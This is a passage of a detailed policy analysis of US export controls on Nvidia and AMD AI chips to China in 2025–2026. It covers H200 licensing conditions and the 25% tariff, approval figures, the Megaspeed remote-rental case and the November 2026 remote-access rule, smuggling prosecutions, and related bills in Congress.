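Exports of each chip to China are also limited to half the total TPP that the maker has shipped for use in the United States. The count runs from the day the chip first went on sale to American customers until the day of the application. If a company had shipped a million units of a chip at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Past American purchases count even if the buyers have since moved on to better chips. Half the American supply of an old chip is much less than half of American computing power, since American companies also have Blackwell chips.

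Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch. Testing guards against a seller shipping a stronger chip under a weaker chip's name, but BIS cannot use it to track what happens after delivery.

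The rule relies heavily on the buyer to enforce its ban on military use. The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, and the buyer may not give such users remote access. A Chinese cloud company is therefore responsible for keeping the Chinese military off its own servers. The exporter has to obtain the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, describe the physical security of the site, and list any remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other named countries. BIS says it will routinely check what applicants certify, but inspecting a data centre in China requires the Chinese government's cooperation.

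Under one of the conditions, companies that rent out computing power may not transfer model weights trained on the licensed chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on licensed H200s.

### The 25% charge

The Constitution forbids any “Tax or Duty” on goods exported from a state, and the Supreme Court has enforced the ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the amount depended on the cargo's value rather than the exporter's use of the port. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids fees for considering a licence application. Taking 15% of H20 revenue in return for licences came close to violating both prohibitions. The government could answer that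 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, although a company that can't sell without a licence is in a weak position to refuse.

For the H200, the administration chose a different method. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. The Constitution allows tariffs on imports, and Trump imposed this one under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. But he exempted chips for American data centres, so the tariff falls mainly on chips imported for re-export. A court looking at its practical effect might well call it an export tax. The January rule does not mention the tariff.

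The question of whether the payment is legal may never reach a judge, because Nvidia, the obvious company to bring the case, would be challenging a payment that helped it get permission to sell the chips.

There is also a policy objection to the government taking a share of the sales. If a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment to the Treasury does not make it less dangerous. A government that receives a quarter of the proceeds also has a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

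### Approvals and deliveries

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures for the licences on 19 November 2026, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26%, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would amount to nearly 18 times the basic three-year allowance that the Diffusion Rule offered a country in its middle group.

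The US approved sales of 150,000 chips to Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the former American official Chris McGuire called it astonishing that over 30% of the chips “sent to China” had gone to companies on that list. He also questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

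The percentage is right, since the four companies' approvals add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. But the entries are labelled “Approved, not shipped”, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Inquisitr notes that BIS cleared some of the buyers' licences before the Pentagon added them to its list. The January rule also uses its own definition of a military user and does not refer to the list, so approving a sale to Alibaba did not necessarily break the rule. That definition may be too narrow. The Commerce Department answered its critics by pointing to the rule's added security requirements, and Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

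H200 chips reached China slowly. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the US government had cleared about ten companies to buy them but that none had received any. In July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and several other large internet companies later obtained similar numbers.

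Even those buyers could not freely use all the chips they were allowed to buy. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them.

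Nvidia's accounts are the best evidence of the total. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips, or about 9% of the number approved. The real figure could be quite different, because Nvidia gave no unit count and "Hopper products" could include H20s or complete systems. If the 25% applied to all of these sales, the government's share would have been about $600 million.

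Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule remained in force, so Nvidia could still apply to sell them.

### What 10,000 H200s add

ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received 10,000 H200s. That many H200s have a combined TPP of about 158 million. The table compares them with the H20 and with Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip of 2025. The 910C performs about 780 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500.

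| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Number needed to match the TPP of 10,000 H200s | Number needed to match their memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 66,900 | 12,000 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3.2 | 12,700 | 15,000 |

Which of the last two columns matters depends on the work. Training a model is mostly arithmetic, so TPP is the better guide. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 H200s for 90 days and achieves 40% of their theoretical speed. At 16 bits each chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second, which gives:

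10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

At the same efficiency, the same number of 910Cs would need about 114 days, and the same number of H20s about 600 days. In practice, the gap between the H200 and the 910C is probably wider, because Nvidia's software is more mature and large clusters lose time whenever a chip fails or waits for data.

To produce each new word or word fragment, a chip running a finished model has to read much of the model from memory, and it often spends more time reading than calculating. An H20 can therefore come close to an H200 at this work, which explains why the government worried about the H20's bandwidth in April 2025 even though its TPP was so low. Running models also matters more than it used to, because AI agents and models that reason at length produce a lot of text for each task.

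So the H200 decision helped Chinese developers most with training. Ten thousand chips are a useful but not transformative addition for a company of ByteDance's size. The full 879,868 would have made a much bigger difference. If they were all H200s, matching their TPP would take about 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang, whom Nvidia reinstated on 23 November after Trump intervened, has defended sales to China throughout. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than anyone else. Selling China limited numbers of an older chip is consistent with both principles.

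The case for selling these chips to China is that Chinese developers will stay on Nvidia's software and Huawei will lose the customers it needs to improve. The claim about software has some support. Exporters applied to send 3.4 million chips. Even if some asked for more than they expected to get, they would be unlikely to have applied for that many if Chinese companies had been content with domestic chips.

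But Chinese companies that want Nvidia's chips may still be able to switch to others. ByteDance and Tencent can afford engineers to maintain code for two kinds of chip. Most developers write their models in frameworks such as PyTorch, which can run on different hardware, and AI coding tools make it cheaper to convert code that is tied to Nvidia's chips. A company could also train a model on H200s and then serve it to customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, in which case the American chips would help create demand for Huawei's.

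Whether H200 sales to China take customers from Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose Chinese companies want computing power equal to a million H200s and domestic factories can supply the equivalent of 400,000. The first 600,000 imported H200s would add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei, which would have sold everything it made anyway. Only imports beyond those 600,000 would displace domestic chips.

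Supporters of sales can answer that competition from Nvidia hurts Huawei even when Huawei sells every chip it makes. Without that competition, Huawei can charge more and spend the profits on research, and investors will fund new factories if they expect Nvidia to stay out of China. This argument is reasonable about the long run, but it means accepting more Chinese computing power now in return for a weaker Huawei later.

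Beijing also influences whether China becomes dependent on American chips. It can restrict imports when they threaten domestic chipmakers and relax the restrictions when its AI companies run short of chips, as it did for the small shipments of August 2026. James judged that the H200 had arrived too late, with domestic chips already taking over the market. When Huang returned in November, Chinese state-backed media renewed their calls for technological self-reliance, according to *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). This evidence supports the critics' main reply, that China will buy American chips only until it can replace them.

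China might still take ten years to replace Nvidia if sales continue and five if they stop, and that delay would be worth something to the United States. But American policy has been poorly designed to produce that delay. A company that lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and to new H200s in November 2026 has good reason to keep a second supplier, even an inferior one. The 25% charge makes matters worse because either the customer pays more, which helps Huawei, or Nvidia earns less, which weakens the argument that Chinese sales pay for American research.

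Deliveries to China so far have been too small to test the theory. It looks more plausible for countries like Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, whose governments want computing power and are not trying to build a replacement for Nvidia.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. A month later BIS put a similar condition in the H200 rule, requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. BIS can drop that condition without Congress, which it could not have done if the act had become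 law.

The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a way for Congress to review individual sales. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 borrowed from the procedure for arms exports. Congressional committees would have had 30 days to examine a proposed chip licence, and Congress could have blocked it by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so stopping a sale the president wanted would normally have taken two-thirds of both chambers. The bill would have been more likely to publicise large sales than to block them, since Congress would have learned of them beforehand.

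By December 2026 a direct ban had become the main part of the bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that it would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed. On 3 December he agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the 2027 defence bill. At that day's hearing with Huang, Scott said the “door must be slammed shut” on advanced chips going to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

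Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, opposed the ban and urged Congress to keep such additions out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. But the negotiated text, released on 8 December, contains all three bills, as Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports. The GAIN AI Act is not among them. Both chambers still had to hold their final votes, and Bloomberg expected them to pass the defence bill within days.

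A Blackwell ban would change little at first, because BIS already applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for chips that powerful. It would mainly stop the president from relaxing that policy in a trade deal, as Trump did with the H200. The ban would not cover the H200, which is a generation older, so Nvidia could resume applying for licences under the January rule.

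## Megaspeed and the 2026 rule on rented chips abroad

A ban on Blackwell sales would stop Nvidia from shipping those chips to China, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent the same chips in Malaysia or Indonesia without anyone needing an American licence.

### How a company could rent what it could not buy

Suppose an internet company in Hangzhou, China, wanted 10,000 H100s in 2024. Nvidia needed a licence to ship them there, and BIS would almost certainly have refused it. Because of the headquarters test, the company's Malaysian subsidiary could not take delivery either. But a Singaporean company without a Chinese parent could buy the chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, then rent the Chinese company access to them. Engineers in Hangzhou could send their data to Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights, while the chips stayed where the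 exporter had lawfully sent them.

This was possible because the 2009 opinion put rented computing outside the export regulations, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes. A customer who logs in to a distant server receives the results of a calculation, but no hardware or code. BIS kept this view as the value of rented computing grew enormously.

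According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Carrying the data on drives meant they did not need a fast connection. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

### Megaspeed's purchases and customers

The best-known company in this trade is Megaspeed International, a Singaporean "neocloud", or cloud company specialising in renting out AI chips. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Between 2023 and 2024, its assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site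 tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes Megaspeed as Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and says Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation.

Estimates of what Megaspeed bought vary widely. According to Thairath, Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data found imports of at least $4.6 billion by November 2025, or about 136,000 Nvidia chips, more than half of them Blackwell chips. The New York Times had earlier put the purchases at about $2 billion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals. Some of the gap may come from orders that Nvidia never filled, since Megaspeed had reportedly planned to buy another $3.2 billion of equipment before it stopped ordering in July 2025. The customs figure is probably the best estimate of what arrived.

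Megaspeed operated in several data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Thairath names Alibaba as a customer. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes the business as selling computing capacity to Chinese technology giants. Such sales were legal on the usual reading of the law.

Megaspeed's ownership gets less attention than whether it sent chips to China, but could matter as much legally. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Shanghai, sellers would have needed a licence for every advanced chip they sent it after the headquarters test took effect in November 2023, whatever it did with the chips. On paper, Megaspeed belongs to Swiftdata, another Singaporean company, and AsiaOne found two Singapore citizens listed as officers of both. But a New York Times investigation used records to trace the ownership to shell companies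 run from Shanghai, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion worth of Nvidia processors*. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties.

### The investigations

In mid-November, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published an unusual joint statement about the case. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing signs that it might be diverting chips. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive. Media reports cited by AsiaOne said she stepped down as managing director in November 2023, so either she came back or her formal title didn't reflect her role. The Justice Department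 then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

According to Tom's Hardware, inspectors reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates. Someone may have planned to ship them on to China, but new servers are also stored while a data centre waits for power or cooling. The article describes a Singapore office with two employees who did not know what the company did, and a tiny Malaysian storefront with no engineers. A company can hire contractors to run its servers, but this is a strange setup for one with $3 billion in assets.

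Free Malaysia Today reported a more serious claim on 28 November 2026, that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. If it is true, someone moved banned hardware into China, which is a separate matter from renting chips abroad. Huang's link to the data centre does not show that Megaspeed supplied the chips, but it gives investigators an obvious reason to count the chips Megaspeed still has.

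Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed under domestic law. Singapore does not enforce other governments' export controls, so its case concerns possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant, as Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reported. Megaspeed has since announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

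Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms evade export controls. Singapore police were also investigating whether it had broken local law. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted. The case also drew attention to remote access, through which Chinese firms can rent computing power from chips housed outside China.

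*美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarises press reports of delays in the US response to Megaspeed. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025, and the Financial Times reported that Commerce delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. The Commerce and Justice Departments described Justice's takeover of the case as the normal step after an inspection. That is plausible, but they did not address the alleged contact or the Entity List in their statement.

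### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS released the 132-page text. BIS issued it without first asking for comments, but will accept them until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" for the same chips that earlier rules called "artificial intelligence" chips, because an executive order changed the official term.

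The central provision concerns data centres that serve Chinese customers. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to a company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A server maker therefore cannot protect itself by never asking who a data centre's tenants are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. It will review licence applications case by case.

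The rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, whichever foreign country the data centre is in. A site in Norway that rents enough chips to Tencent is covered, as is one in Malaysia. A foreign manufacturer also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into its own servers. Foreign-made products are often exempt from American controls if the controlled American parts make up a small enough share of their value, but Morrison Foerster says this exemption does not apply here.

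BIS had to deal with the possibility that a data centre would buy chips for one group of customers and later rent them to another. The export regulations already define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, so a chip can be "transferred" without being moved. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses some of that business and wants to rent 1,000 of them to Tencent. It needs a licence to do so, even though the original sale was lawful. A company that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export would also need one.

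Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they “face future export restrictions.” The threat probably reflects the limits of export law, since continuing an existing service involves no new shipment and perhaps no new transfer. But a data centre needs replacement parts and new generations of chips, and BIS can cut those off.

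The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a website shows its users, because BIS does not consider them the same national security threat. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to run TikTok's recommendations. But the same chips can train a language model, so the operator has to know what its customer is running, which may be harder than identifying the customer.

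### What 758 H100s can train

BIS set the threshold for a significant amount of computing power at 12 million TPP. The number of chips this allows depends on the model:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

Renting 758 H100s at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour would cost about $17 million a year, which a start-up could afford. If Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips had all been H100s, they would have come to about 180 times the threshold. The true figure is higher because more than half were Blackwell chips.

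The previous section's example of a 90-day training run at 40% efficiency gives an idea of what a customer could do just under the limit:

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Developers estimate the number of operations needed to train a standard language model as six times its number of parameters (adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in its training data. By that estimate, 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations are enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens.

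DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia had made for China with the H100's processing speed but slower connections to other chips. A cluster of 758 H100s provides about 18,200 chip-hours a day, so it could repeat that run in about five months. Meta reported that training the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, also released in 2024, took 30.8 million H100-hours, which the same cluster would need more than four and a half years to provide.

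So a customer below the threshold could train a model close to the best open-weight models of 2024, but nothing near the 2026 frontier. It could also adapt a larger existing model, generate training data, or run a finished model for a fair number of users. BIS has left room for ordinary business and much academic research, and accepts that this also allows some useful AI development.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites with a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot connect ten buildings with 700 H100s each and count each building separately. But a customer might rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators, none of which could see the other contracts. It would be hard to train one large model this way, because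 the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites might make them count as linked. Running a finished model or many small experiments needs no such connection, so the customer could use all 7,000 chips for those jobs.

It is unclear whether BIS counts several Chinese customers at one site separately or together. Its summary refers to computing supplied to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, while its longer explanation refers to computing supplied to "an entity". If BIS counts each customer separately, ten Chinese start-ups could each rent 700 H100s in the same building without a licence. If it adds them together, the operator would need a licence to serve more than one of them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to these customers from the rest, and says how BIS adds up computing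 power is a key subject for comments.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. A buyer is exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transactions.

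Microsoft could therefore receive 10,000 Blackwell chips at a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one. The difference has a security reason, because BIS can question and punish American companies more easily. But it also gives those companies a commercial advantage over local competitors, which a government that hoped to build its own cloud industry will notice. The new rule also puts these five countries in a worse position than most of the others in the Diffusion Rule's middle group.

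The cost to Nvidia depends on how fast BIS issues licences. Large data centres take years to plan, and lenders want to see reliable tenants before they finance one. According to Tom's Hardware, Bridge Data Centres had begun talks in 2026 to raise about $6 billion for expansion in Thailand and was seeking at least $5 billion in loans for Malaysia. Both plans now depend partly on licences, either for the chips or for the Chinese companies that might rent them.

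Existing services have until February to comply, so it is too early to count cancelled contracts, but a rough calculation shows how much business might be at risk. ByteDance alone was expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, that is enough for nearly 450,000 H100s. Rented full-time at $2.50 an hour each, they would bring in close to $10 billion a year. The actual loss should be much smaller, because recommender systems are exempt, BIS may approve some of the other uses, and other customers would rent some of the chips.

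### Were the earlier rentals already unlawful?

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS used the rule to make claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. The firm calls those claims significant but contestable. If BIS means that many of the rentals were already unlawful, operators could face penalties for business that they and their lawyers thought was legal.

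The best argument for that view rests on the headquarters test, which covers chips "destined for" Chinese-owned companies, in the words of the law-firm alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). If Alibaba signed a five-year contract for every chip in a new building, and the operator then ordered the chips to Alibaba's specifications, an official could reasonably argue that the chips were destined for Alibaba, even though the invoice named someone else. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud company with hundreds of customers, one of which is Chinese.

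The 2009 opinion on rented computing and its reaffirmation in 2014 count against the view that supplying chips for any large Chinese rental already needed a licence. In May 2025, BIS issued a narrow warning that supplying a data centre might require a licence if the supplier knew that the centre would train models for Chinese companies and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS would have had little reason to add that condition if all large Chinese rentals were already covered. In the November rule, BIS also calls the control on data centres “new” and describes it as an extension of existing ones.

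The operators probably have the stronger argument, except where a Chinese company effectively controlled the hardware. Megaspeed may be such a case, depending on who owned it and what rights its contracts gave its customers.

### The dispute over who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts chip rules and sends them to other departments for comment. This time it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had “resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end,” as TechSpot reports.

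The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the week before that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had stood in the way. On the day BIS released the rule, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News. Trump left for Asia that day, expecting to meet Xi.

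McGuire's account may be a little too simple. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in other countries, which could help the department answer its critics. Commerce may have long worked on the rule and still resisted issuing it, or other departments may have replaced its draft with a stricter one. Either way, Commerce did not choose the final text, but it has to decide licence applications and could loosen the rule considerably in practice by approving most of them.

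### Is renting safer than selling?

Nvidia has defended renting chips outside China to Chinese companies as a way to maintain American leadership in AI, according to Thairath. There is also a good security argument for it. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia can close a Chinese customer's account in minutes, so if relations with China collapsed, every rented chip could go to someone else the next day. The operator can also see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. The Trump administration seems to accept part of this reasoning, since it reportedly allowed Chinese companies to buy H200s on condition that most of the chips stayed outside the mainland.

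Renting chips to a customer is clearly safer than selling them if the customer uses them to run models. A company running a chatbot needs the chips every day, and loses the service when the operator closes its account. Renting offers much less protection against training, the use that BIS emphasises in the rule's summary, because the customer needs the chips only until training ends and then keeps the weights.

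Even for training, selling a chip gives a customer more than renting it out does. A buyer that keeps a chip for five years can use it for about twenty 90-day training runs, while someone who rents it for 90 days can use it for one. The buyer can also lend the chip to the army without anyone outside China finding out.

Operators can monitor rented chips only to a limited extent. Monitoring costs money, and an operator earns more by keeping the customer. The operator can see that a thousand chips have been busy for six weeks, which suggests training, but it cannot easily tell whether the model is for online shopping or military planning without reading the customer's code and data. Few companies would rent from an operator that did read them. Customers and operators can also hide behind intermediaries. American investigators spent more than a year on the Megaspeed case without publicly establishing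 who was behind the company or where all its chips were.

Renting looks safest when a large, well-known operator does it under a licence that names the customer and limits the amount of computing. American officials would then know more about the computing than they could learn about chips in China, and could stop it at short notice. BIS could approve such arrangements under the new rule, since it reviews applications case by case. If it refuses nearly all of them, some of the Chinese demand will go to Huawei or to smugglers, and the United States will lose both the money and the information.

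### The Remote Access Security Act

In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. Lawler told Congress that existing controls on physical exports let China “access our tech through the cloud.” ABC News reported on 16 November 2026 that the bill had passed the House but had not become law.

The November rule does much of what the bill was meant to do, but it regulates rentals indirectly, through the export and transfer of chips to data centres abroad. Delivering a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so a Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips there appears not to need a licence under the rule, although it could train the same model there as in Malaysia. The bill would let the government control access to chips wherever they are. It would also give the policy a firmer legal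 basis than BIS's reading of words such as "transfer", which a later administration could change as easily as this one changed its view of rented computing.

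## Smuggled chips and proposals to verify where chips are

Nobody outside China can cut off access to a chip once smugglers have taken it into the country, whereas a data centre operator in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer who rents its chips. The smuggled chip's new owner has also accepted none of the conditions that BIS attaches to a licensed H200. Smuggling is harder to measure than renting because the people who know most about it have good reason to keep quiet.

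### How chips reach China

In most of the known cases, a buyer with no obvious tie to China orders servers and says it will use them itself, or names a customer who could lawfully have them. The buyer may be a shell company or a real business in another line of work. Once the servers arrive, someone resells them or sends them on, often through a third country and with false papers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that the buyer is usually a little-known company that orders and receives far more chips than it has a clear use for.

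In Operation Gatekeeper, U.S. federal investigators pursued a chip-smuggling network with links to Houston. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. That would be about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. The government also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

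FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* lists fairly ordinary methods: falsified shipping papers, misleading descriptions of the goods and concealment of the real recipients. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and sentencing was due on 18 February 2026. Agents also arrested Benlin Yuan, the Canadian head of an IT company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen who owned a technology company in New York. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate export law and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods.

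The department announced the case in December 2025, the same month Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Some of Hsu's shipments contained H200s, but all of his shipments would still have needed a licence under the new policy.

A second case is about 15 times as large. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald relays a report that OBON, a firm in Bangkok, received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. If the allegation is true, anyone who compared the orders with the available power would have had reason to ask where the servers were going.

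In the newest case, an indictment that became public in December 2026 accuses Shuwei Shao, who owns and runs a Chinese electronics company, of working with Megaspeed to finance AI servers and help ship them to China. Haslam (2026), in *Chinese electronics CEO indicted over claims he worked with Megaspeed*, describes it as the first to allege directly that Megaspeed took part in evading export controls. Megaspeed has denied smuggling any chips.

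Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that universities on an American blacklist had obtained Nvidia hardware. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. A drone distributor owned the servers and had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

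### Huang's change of position

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China. He pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. But freight companies move heavy goods every day, and a smuggler with convincing papers does not need to hide them. Hsu's group was still active that month, and investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed the same month.

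Huang gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. “Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled,” he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a “very complicated” supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

In his written statement, Huang concedes less about Nvidia itself. He says he believes the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so. "Knowledge" in export law covers more than what a seller actually believed, so investigators will want to know what Nvidia's staff had reason to suspect. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix's transcript.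 The public evidence does not show whether Huang was dishonest in 2025 or had not looked hard enough.

### How many chips got through

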